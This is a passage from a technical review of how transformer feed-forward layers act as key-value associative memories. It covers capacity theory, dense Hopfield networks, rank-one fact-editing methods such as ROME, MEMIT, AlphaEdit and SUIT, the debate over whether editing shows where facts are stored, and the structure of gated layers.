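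In this layer, no key detects a meaningful pattern and every value is a mixture of all N outputs, yet the layer still retrieves every pair. A feed-forward layer can therefore work well as an associative memory even when none of its neurons makes sense individually, so the claim that the layer is an associative memory is separate from the claim that each neuron is an entry.

*Understanding Factual Recall* also reports experiments training linear and feed-forward memories to match N inputs with N different outputs. The largest N learned with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts, with N log N proportional to d² for the linear memory and to md for the feed-forward one.

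The assumptions limit how far these results apply to real facts. The linear memory result assumes that no two inputs share an output, but real facts often share answers, since many people were born in the same city. If there are only two possible outputs, u_1 and u_2, retrieval depends on the row vector (u_1 − u_2)ᵀW, which has d numbers, so it uses only d of the d² degrees of freedom in W. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies how the error of outer-product memories falls with more data and more weights. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, its analysis covers the case of few outputs and many inputs.

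Random vectors are also a strong assumption, though the theory tolerates some departures from it. Giorlandino and colleagues note that stretching the Gaussian keys or values along some directions leaves the linear threshold unchanged, because the matrix can undo the stretching. That argument does not cover clusters of nearly identical keys. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) passes the keys through a finite set of random functions before storing them and relates crosstalk to how similar the keys are after this step.

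### Storage in a one-layer transformer

Nichani and colleagues extended their result to a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The transformer must find a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among unrelated tokens and predict the answer. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. The transformer can answer every question if its feed-forward layer has at least S × R weights, up to logarithmic factors. That layer must also have about as many neurons as there are facts sharing one answer, and the attention layer must be large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

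Given enough dimensions, a transformer with no feed-forward layer can also store all the facts in its attention matrices. In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention weights, and vice versa. Storage theory therefore does not imply that a trained model keeps its facts in the feed-forward layers.

Whatever its design, a memory needs about N log₂ M bits to answer all N inputs correctly if each answer is random among M possibilities. When the frequency of the x-th most common fact falls as x^(−α), with α above 1, the best possible loss with B bits falls as B^(1−α). For α = 1.5, halving this loss takes four times as many bits. A feed-forward memory reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by storing the most common facts first.

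### Dense associative memories

Many associative memories store single patterns instead of pairs and recover a pattern from a damaged copy. John Hopfield's 1982 network does this with N units whose states are +1 or −1. Its matrix is Kohonen's sum with each pattern as both key and value. The network flips units one at a time to lower an energy function, which is low near the stored patterns. It can store about 0.14N random patterns. Removing the correlations between patterns raises the limit to N, much as the pseudoinverse allows d independent keys.

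Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, changed the energy function to

E = −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ · σ),

where σ is the current state, ξ_μ is a stored pattern, and F(x) = x^n. The case n = 2 is the original network. A higher power makes a close match count for much more than a partial one. The number of random patterns that the network can hold without errors is then about

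N^(n−1) / (2 · (2n − 3)!! · log N),

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. With N = 1,000, this gives about 72 patterns for n = 2, 24,000 for n = 3 and 4.8 million for n = 4.

The larger capacity requires more weights because the network stores each pattern as a separate row of N numbers. The 24,000 patterns take up 24 million weights.

Krotov and Hopfield showed that a network with this energy corresponds to a feed-forward network with one hidden neuron per stored pattern. If F raises positive inputs to the power n and maps negative inputs to zero, the activation function does the same with the power n − 1, so ReLU corresponds to n = 2 and squared ReLU to n = 3. Each hidden neuron holds one memory, as in the per-neuron reading but unlike in Nichani and colleagues' construction.

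They trained such networks, with 2,000 memories each, to recognise handwritten digits. With n = 2, many memories contributed to each decision, and each memory resembled a feature that several digits share. With n = 20 or 30, a few memories made the decision, and many looked like whole digits. The example networks had test errors of 1.51% for n = 2, 1.44% for n = 3, 1.61% for n = 20 and 1.80% for n = 30. These were small image classifiers, but they show that the same kind of network can combine many partial matches or look up a few whole patterns, depending on its activation function.

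Modern Hopfield networks, which Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in 2020, retrieve with a softmax. Giorlandino and colleagues report that the number of patterns these networks can store grows exponentially with the dimension. But the softmax prevents exact removal by subtraction, because deleting one pattern changes the weight of every other.

### Training inputs as keys

Irie and colleagues derive a different set of keys and values from how a network learns. A linear layer y = Wx starts from initial weights W_0. At each training step, gradient descent takes the input x_t, computes how the loss depends on the output, and changes the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is an outer product, (gradient with respect to y) x_tᵀ. Let e_t be the gradient with respect to y times minus the learning rate. This error signal is the direction in which changing the output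 would have reduced the loss. After T training inputs,

W = W_0 + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ, and so Wx = W_0 x + Σ_t (x_t · x) e_t.

The trained layer's weights are exactly its initial weights plus a linear associative memory whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are their error signals. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that this result goes back to work on perceptrons in the 1960s, and their contribution was to compute this sum for real networks. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, because Adam rescales each entry of the update separately.

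In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits, recording 384,000 training inputs per layer. For each test image they added up the matches x_t · x by class. In the last layer, the class with the largest total was the network's answer for 85% of the images it classified correctly and 60% of those it misclassified. The matches explain much of the network's behaviour, though they do not include the values, which are the error signals.

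They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45% because of crosstalk from the clothing pairs, although the terms from the digit training were all still in the sum. In one example, a handwritten "1" matched the training inputs for "1" but also those for dresses, which shared an output with the digit 3, and the network classified it as a 3.

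The three senses of "key" differ as follows, for a feed-forward layer with first matrix K and second matrix V.

| Sense | Key | Number of keys | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A row k_i of K | One per neuron | The column v_i of V |
| Activation key | The coefficients f(Kx) | One per input | The output V f(Kx) |
| Training input | x_t for K, f(Kx_t) for V | One per training token | The error signal e_t |

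Keys in the third sense exist only as a record of training, so one cannot recover them from a finished model. For a large model, there are also far too many to list.

The formula connects them to the neurons, however. Reading it one column at a time for V gives

v_i = (initial v_i) + Σ_t a_{t,i} e_t,

where a_{t,i} is neuron i's coefficient on training input t. In the network's last layer, leaving aside layer normalisation, the error signal is the learning rate times the output vector of the token that actually came next, minus the average output vector under the model's prediction. A last-layer value therefore accumulates the tokens that followed the texts on which its neuron was active, to the extent that the model did not already predict them. In lower layers the error signal also includes the effects of every later layer that reads the stream. This is an argument from the training rule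 and no experiment, but it fits Geva and colleagues' finding that values match next tokens only in the upper layers.

K can be read the same way, with each neuron's key equal to its initial value plus a weighted sum of training inputs. With ReLU, inputs that leave the neuron inactive have weight zero. Training therefore moves a key only toward or away from inputs that activated its neuron.

### What is true of every matrix

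Any matrix W with d columns stores d key-value pairs exactly, since any d linearly independent vectors k_i can serve as keys, with W k_i as their values. Like the feed-forward sum over neurons, this holds even for random weights. Irie and colleagues note that the pairs are not unique, because the same W can be split into outer products in many ways. Their own formula gives one particular set of pairs, but it also holds whatever the network has learned, because it follows from the training rule alone. The capacity theorems describe what some matrix can do with random vectors, so they do not show that a trained matrix does the same.

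A claim about a trained model has to go further. An example is that the activation key for a prompt about France retrieves a value that favours "Paris", and that other prompts have keys different enough for their answers to be unaffected. Whether this holds depends on how much real activation keys overlap, and the random vectors in the theorems are a poor guide to that. ReLU coefficients are never negative, so the dot product of two activation keys cannot be negative. If the dot products k_i · x behaved like independent normal variables with mean zero, the activation keys of two unrelated inputs would have a cosine similarity of 1/π, about 0.32, compared with about zero for random vectors.

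Sparse activity reduces the overlap. Li and colleagues found that an average of 2.7% of neurons are active in T5. At that level, the same calculation gives about 0.02, assuming that the active neurons are independent for each input and their coefficients follow the same distribution. Subtracting the average key also helps, since Abdulla and colleagues found that a component common to all their keys otherwise dominates the crosstalk. Methods that edit facts by adding an outer product to the second matrix depend on these overlaps being small or on correcting for them.

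## Rank-one editing and the second matrix as a memory

The best-known method of this kind is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change single facts in trained models. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object, for example with "Paris", by adding a rank-one matrix to the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. All other weights stay the same.

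ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory. The key for a fact is the activation key at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output there. Meng and colleagues chose this token and a middle layer (layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL) by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name and tests which internal states restore the right answer. They hypothesize that middle layers turn a vector that encodes a subject into one that encodes the subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

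### Deriving the update

Bau, Liu and colleagues used the update formula before ROME, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), to edit StyleGANv2, a network that generates images. They treated the features at one image location as a key and the pattern a layer draws around that location as its value. One edit to a generator of church scenes replaced tower tops with treetops in every image, and an edit to a generator of horse pictures put hats on the horses.

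Suppose W stores a set of pairs with the least total squared error, where the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V. Then W satisfies WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The edited matrix Ŵ must return a chosen value v* for a chosen key k* and otherwise keep the total error as small as possible:

minimise |ŴK − V|² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the constraint by introducing a vector of unknowns, Λ, with one entry per output dimension. Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

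ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and provided it has an inverse,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Putting this into the constraint Ŵk* = v* gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k* · C⁻¹k*).

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the output wanted for k* and the current output. The vector C⁻¹k* determines which inputs the edit affects, because the edit changes the output for any activation key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k*) · k.

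Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and we edit the second, so k* = (0.6, 0.8). Then C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), C⁻¹k* = (0, 1.25), and k* · C⁻¹k* = 1. The edit adds the gap v* − Wk* to the second key's output and leaves the first key's output unchanged, since (0, 1.25) · (1, 0) = 0. An update along k* itself, W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ, would also give the second key its new value, but it would change the first key's output by 0.6 of the gap.

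The edit leaves the first key's output unchanged only because there are no more keys than dimensions. With a third stored key at (0.8, 0.6), the formula changes the first key's output by −0.23 times the gap and the third key's by 0.67 times the gap. The naive update would change them by 0.6 and 0.96 times the gap.

The edit adds a multiple of Λ to each neuron's value, and the multiple for neuron i is entry i of C⁻¹k*. In the two-key example the first entry is zero, so only the second neuron's value changes. In a real layer an entry is unlikely to be exactly zero, so inserting one fact changes nearly all the layer's values.

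The derivation assumes that W is the best memory for some set of pairs, but this is true of any matrix, even one with random weights. The formula gives the smallest total squared change to the outputs for the chosen keys even in an untrained layer. The algebra would therefore work whether or not training used W as a memory, so it isn't evidence that training did.

### Choosing C, k* and v*

Nobody knows which keys a trained layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text. They use keys from all tokens, not only those in subjects' names. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because the overall scale cancels between Λ and C⁻¹k*. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, far fewer than the 100,000 keys, so the edit usually has to change some outputs slightly, as in the three-key example.

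The activation key at the subject's last token depends on the words before it, so Meng and colleagues compute k* by having the model generate short random texts, placing the subject's name after each one, and averaging the resulting activation keys. Their main text describes 50 of these prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but their appendix describes 20, each 5 or 10 tokens long. Without any prefix, ROME's overall score on their main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

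They find v* by gradient descent with all the weights fixed. The search is for a vector z that, in place of the layer's output at the subject's last token, makes the rest of the model produce the new object o*. It minimises

−(average over j) log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + 100 · D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′)).

Here p is a prompt for the fact, x_j is a random prefix, and P_z is the model's probability with z in place. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, to limit how far the model's predictions for the prompt p′, the subject's name followed by "is a", move from the original ones. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

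Bau and colleagues could not compute Λ directly, because their layers apply non-linear steps after the matrix. They used the formula only for the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by optimisation.

### Results for single edits

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a set of questions with factual answers. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2%. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%. MEND, a separate network trained to predict weight changes, reached 75.9%, or 99.4% when trained on zsRE. On rephrased questions, ROME did worse than two such networks trained on zsRE, which scored 90.0% and 99.3%. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed for any method, but the researchers consider this a weak test because damage is most likely among closely related subjects.

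They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome". The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them, in percent. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. The true object should stay more probable for similar subjects that share it, such as the Louvre.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
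|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE (predicts weight changes) | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME scored well in all three columns. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. Knowledge Neurons, the method closest to the per-neuron reading, finds about ten or fewer neurons that seem to express a fact and changes their values, but this hardly changed the model's answers. This is evidence that activation keys are easier to edit with, although the comparison includes only one neuron-based method.

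The scores are lenient because they compare only two objects, so the new one need not be the model's top answer. In a separate test, 15 volunteers compared texts from models with 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text than text from limited fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact, but they also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### Other facts about the same subject

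None of the three scores measures what happens to the subject's other properties, which ROME's choice of key puts at risk. In a GPT model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The prompts "Sonic Drift 2 was developed by" and "Sonic Drift 2 is a" are identical up to the end of the name, so they produce the same key there, and no change to W can give them different outputs. The edit must therefore use the same vector v* for every prompt that begins with the name. C⁻¹ does not solve this, because it separates only keys that differ.

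Meng and colleagues call the resulting damage essence drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a video game, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The drift term in the search for v* is meant to prevent this, but it covers only one kind of prompt. GPT-J seemed to preserve the subject's nature better in the few examples they show.

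Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is"; that takes a second edit. This fits a memory keyed by the subject's name, because the two prompts have different subjects.

### From one edit to thousands

Repeating ROME damages the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-J 10,000 times in sequence, using facts from zsRE. The model then got 21.0% of the edited facts right, down from 26.4% before any editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Each edit had met its own constraint exactly, but nothing kept later edits from overwriting earlier ones.

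Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts many pairs at once. It drops the exact constraint and minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their gaps as the columns of R, the change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled activation keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. For a single new key k, this update equals ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k · C₀⁻¹k. In the two-key example with C₀ = C, q is 1, so the memory returns the average of the old and new values.

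MEMIT compensates by spreading the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It finds the residual stream vector that the model needs after the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order so that each supplies part of what is still missing. Layer 3 supplies a sixth, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies all that is left. After 10,000 zsRE edits, GPT-J's accuracy was 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on rephrased versions of them. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost unchanged.

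MEMIT can also fail when edits arrive in many batches. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits. MEMIT's success rate was 98.6% on GPT-J but only 65.7% on Llama 3 8B, where the generated text also became much more repetitive. They argue that MEMIT has to trade off errors on old facts against errors on new ones because it minimises their sum, and that it favours the new facts.

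AlphaEdit instead allows only updates that leave the old keys' outputs unchanged. It multiplies the update by a matrix P that projects onto the null space of the old keys, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their null space is the third axis, so P keeps only the third coordinate. An update along this axis can give the new key (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) any value without changing the protected keys' outputs. But if the new key is (0.6, 0.8, 0), no such update can change its output, because its third coordinate is zero.

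In a real layer with 100,000 sampled keys, hardly any direction is exactly empty. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds the sampled keys, is at most 0.01. Their proof that old outputs stay unchanged therefore holds only approximately in practice, and only for keys like those in the sample. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 94.2% of rephrased ones. Its score on similar subjects, which the edits should not affect, was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% before editing.

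In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) trace much of the remaining damage to the keys. Activation keys for different subjects share a large component, such as whatever marks a proper noun, so an edit along this component affects many subjects. SUIT computes the keys of 10,000 subjects, finds the few directions that account for most of their shared length, and removes these from k*. It also limits the change in the stream to two directions, one chosen to raise the new answer's score and one to lower the old answer's. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 CounterFact edits, in percent.

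| Method | Edits per batch | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| MEMIT | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 96.5 | 90.2 | 16.5 |
| SUIT | 100 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| SUIT | 1 | 99.6 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

The figures for similar subjects are lower than in Fang and colleagues' test because Park and colleagues count only facts the model originally got right and require it to give the same answer again. The shared component explains much of the difference between methods. On prompts about similar subjects, it accounted for 68% of the squared change that MEMIT made to the first edited layer's output, compared with 81% for AlphaEdit and 2% for SUIT. Abdulla and colleagues found the same kind of crosstalk. AlphaEdit's projection does not remove the shared component, although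 the sampled keys should contain it too.

Other researchers have looked for different causes of and remedies for the failures of repeated editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) studies ROME, MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning. *O-Edit* (2024) places successive edits in orthogonal subspaces so that later ones disturb earlier ones less. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) links these failures to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them. The basic model has changed little. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) still treats the whole activation vector as the key and edits only the second matrix.

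### Changing keys instead of values

All these methods change the second matrix, which holds the neurons' values. Changing the first matrix instead would alter when the existing values enter the sum. ROME's formula does not apply there, because the activation function comes between the first matrix and the output. In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one matrix or the other by gradient descent, with everything else fixed, and compared the results. The table gives these results, in percent, for single CounterFact edits and for ten edits at once in GPT-2 XL. The edits succeeded on all the edited prompts.

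| Model | Edits | Matrix changed | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated contexts unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 | Values | 98.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-J | 1 | Keys | 98.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | Values | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | Keys | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | Values | 45.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | Keys | 57.1 | 73.5 |

Changing the keys usually generalised better or did less damage than changing the values, but the result depends heavily on the editing method. ROME changes only the values, and on GPT-J it left similar subjects unaffected about 79% of the time, against 6% for gradient descent on the values. The weakness therefore seems to come from unconstrained gradient descent rather than from editing the values. The two tests may differ in their details, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

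Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to a matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. Llama's feed-forward layers have two input matrices, so there were two ways to tune keys. When they trained on six tasks with rank-8 additions, average accuracy was 68.1% and 68.3% for the two ways of tuning keys and 63.0% for tuning values. At rank 16 it was 67.0%, 68.2% and 59.8%. The order sometimes reversed on single tasks. For example, at rank 8, tuning values gave 67.4% on sorting news posts by topic, while tuning keys gave 55.3% and 56.8%. When they instead trained on general instructions and tested on MMLU, all the variants scored between 46% and 47.2%.

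They suggest that changing how a model uses its knowledge may be more effective than changing the knowledge itself. The experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they measure accuracy without examining what the changed weights do. Changing one key also affects every input that activates its neuron, so keys offer no natural way to target a single fact.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

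Editing has also served as evidence about where models keep facts. The argument runs:

1. Changing the second matrix of one layer changes the model's answer about one subject, in several wordings.
2. The same change leaves answers about similar subjects mostly intact.
3. A change to one component can be this selective only if the component already stored the fact.
4. So the layer stored the fact.

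ROME's results support the first two statements for single edits. The assumption that only a component that already stored a fact can be edited so selectively is doubtful. The formula adds the difference between v* and Wk*, so it works the same way whether Wk* encoded Seattle or something unrelated to the Space Needle. Every CounterFact edit also inserts a false statement, which the model presumably had not stored anywhere.

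Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL and found that its edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing also shows the largest effects. This agreement gave them a stronger argument than the success of the edits alone, and they concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this match for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at several layers. They defined edit success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the tracing effect and edit success should be positively correlated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation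 was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Tracing had placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But such consistent success also counts against the storage argument, because it means that ROME could write a fact at almost any layer, including those where tracing found little. The result was the same with other measures of success, such as rephrased prompts, and with editing tasks closer to storage, such as erasing a fact that the model knows. Across these tasks, tracing explained at most another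 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to store it in some of them.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar, that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, edits should succeed at several layers, so Hase and colleagues' finding does not refute the claim that middle layers store facts. But a successful edit at layer 18 would then not show that the fact was stored at layer 18. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They credit it with identifying the subject's last token, where edits work better on average.

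Another reply is that editing works better in some parts of a model than in others. Meng and colleagues trained the attention weights of layer 33, where tracing shows attention matters most, to produce a new fact. The model gave the new fact for the original prompt but not for rephrased ones. So a component can help produce an answer without being a good place to edit in a new one.

This contrast depends on both places getting an equally good edit, and Wang and Veitch (2025) show how much that matters in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights. An earlier method had selected 16 of its 1,024 attention heads by how well their activations separated true answers from false ones, then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to each. With that edit, the selected heads made the model clearly more truthful than random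 heads did. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own.

The truthfulness experiments concerned a general tendency, and they did not test feed-forward layers or whether an edit spares neighbouring facts. They show that a weak edit can make one place look special, but not that ROME would work equally well at random places. ROME's edit was a closed-form insertion with an optimised value, whereas the attention edit was limited fine-tuning, so the comparison may reflect the method as much as the location.

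The search for v* adds to the doubt, because many vectors can serve as the value. Park and colleagues split the change that earlier methods make to the stream into two parts, one within SUIT's two directions and one at right angles to them. The first part held 24% of the squared length and gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, while the second gave it 0.59. If either part can produce the new answer, neither is likely to be a copy of the value that training stored.

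An edit carries over to rephrased prompts only if the subject's activation key stays similar in different contexts, and it leaves similar subjects unchanged only if their keys differ enough from the edited subject's key. The later layers must also use what the layer adds at the subject's last token. A lookup by subject needs these conditions, and ROME's single-edit results suggest that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J largely meet them. But the conditions would hold equally if training had stored the original fact in another layer, or spread it over many.

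## Gated layers and their two input vectors

The per-neuron reading pairs each value with one key. Most recent open models do not fit this pairing, because their feed-forward layers have two input matrices. Each neuron reads the stream with a gate vector g_i and an up vector u_i, and multiplies the two results, one of them after an activation function f:

y = Σ_i f(g_i · x)(u_i · x) v_i.

Llama 3, on which Fang, Park and their colleagues tested editing methods, has gated layers. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual names, in which the gate projection holds the g_i, the up projection the u_i and the down projection the v_i. Yann Dauphin and others introduced the gated linear unit in 2017, with a sigmoid function that keeps f between 0 and 1. In 2020 Noam Shazeer put variants with other functions into the transformer. SwiGLU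 uses Swish, also called SiLU, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). GeGLU uses GELU, and ReGLU uses ReLU.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines twelve gated models from six families. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use GeGLU.

A third matrix would raise the layer's size from 8d² to 12d² weights if the layer kept 4d neurons, so designers often use fewer. OLMo-7B has a stream of 4,096 numbers and 11,008 neurons per layer, or about 2.7d, which keeps the layer at roughly 8d² weights. Such a layer has a third fewer values than an ungated layer of the same size, and each value has two input vectors.

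### Why models have gates

Shazeer found that gated layers did better than ungated ones and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". Two later papers offer explanations, neither of which involves storing key-value pairs. According to *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026), an ordinary ReLU layer builds its output from straight pieces, while a gated ReLU layer builds it from quadratic ones. When the number of parameters doubles, the gated layer's approximation error falls by a factor of eight, compared with four for the ordinary layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) attributes the advantage mainly to easier training, since gating hardly changed the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

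The two input vectors need to differ. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (Tajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models trained with different feed-forward layers. Perplexity was 25.6 with an ungated GELU layer and 23.6 with SwiGLU. When one matrix served as both the gate and up projection, perplexity was 27.0, worse than with no gate.

If g_i and u_i are the same vector and z is its dot product with the input, the coefficient is z · Swish(z) = z² / (1 + e^(−z)), which is never negative. The shared layer can therefore add its values but never subtract them, which may be one reason for the loss. Tajima and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced expressive power.

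They then used learned masks to assign each weight of a single matrix to either the gate or the up vector. Eight masks over the same matrix gave each neuron eight pairs of vectors, and the neuron's coefficient was the sum of the eight products. This model reached a perplexity of 23.5 with 113 million weights, compared with 23.7 for a SwiGLU model with 141 million. So the gate and up vectors must differ, but they can share the same weights.

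### Adding or subtracting a value

In a two-matrix layer with GELU, a coefficient can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17, while a gated coefficient has no lower limit. The table shows a SwiGLU neuron under four combinations of the gate reading, g_i · x, and the up reading, u_i · x.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Swish of gate reading | Coefficient | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
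| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | adds 1.76 v_i |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | subtracts 1.76 v_i |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 | subtracts 0.27 v_i |
| −1 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | adds 0.27 v_i |

When the gate is open (its reading is positive), the neuron adds its value if the up reading is positive and subtracts it if the up reading is negative. When the gate reading is negative, this reverses and the effect is usually weaker. With ReLU in place of Swish, the last two rows would be zero.

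The effect can be large even when the gate reading is negative. Swish never goes below about −0.28, but it is multiplied by the up reading, which has no limit. If the gate reading is −1.28 and the up reading is −10, the coefficient is 2.8, larger than any in the table.

A negative coefficient subtracts the value, which reverses its ranking of tokens. Working out what a gated neuron promotes therefore requires reading both ends of the ranking and knowing the coefficient's sign in the texts of interest. Geva and colleagues' agreement test uses only the top of the ranking.

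The sign of the value is a matter of convention, because negating both the up vector u_i and the value v_i leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input. A neuron whose value favours "again" is therefore the same as one whose value disfavours "again" and whose up vector points the other way. Changing the sign of the gate vector can't be cancelled in this way, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently.

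### Which vector is the key?

Researchers have restored the key-value reading for gated layers in incompatible ways, and different papers use "gate", "key" and "value" for different parts. The table shows what several papers call each part.

| Paper | g_i (inside the activation function) | u_i (outside it) | v_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoryLLM* | gate | key | value |
| Ye and colleagues | key | gate | value |
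| Tajima and colleagues | gate | value | output |
| Gerstner and Schütze | gate | linear input | output |

In *MemoryLLM* the gate is a learned reweighting that amplifies or suppresses each key's match. Ye and colleagues swap the roles of the two matrices. They keep the key matrix inside the activation function, as in their formula for an ungated layer, and call the matrix that SwiGLU adds outside it the "gating matrix". Tajima and colleagues call the up reading the value, a usage closer to Dauphin's original unit than to the memory reading.

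If the up vector is treated as the key, the match is still graded, since for a fixed gate reading the coefficient is proportional to u_i · x. But the match no longer determines whether the neuron is active. Suppose one text gives an up reading of 5 and a gate reading of −3, and another gives an up reading of 1 and a gate reading of 4. The coefficients are −0.71 and 3.93. Ranking texts by their match with the up vector would put the first text ahead as a trigger example, although the neuron adds its value only in the second.

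If we treat the gate vector as the key, the key again acts somewhat like a switch, because a strongly negative gate reading nearly silences the neuron. But the key then doesn't determine the direction of the effect, since the neuron can add its value in one text and subtract it in another with the same gate reading.

Qiu and colleagues' tuning experiments on Llama 2 did not clearly favour either choice, since tuning either input matrix gave similar average accuracy.

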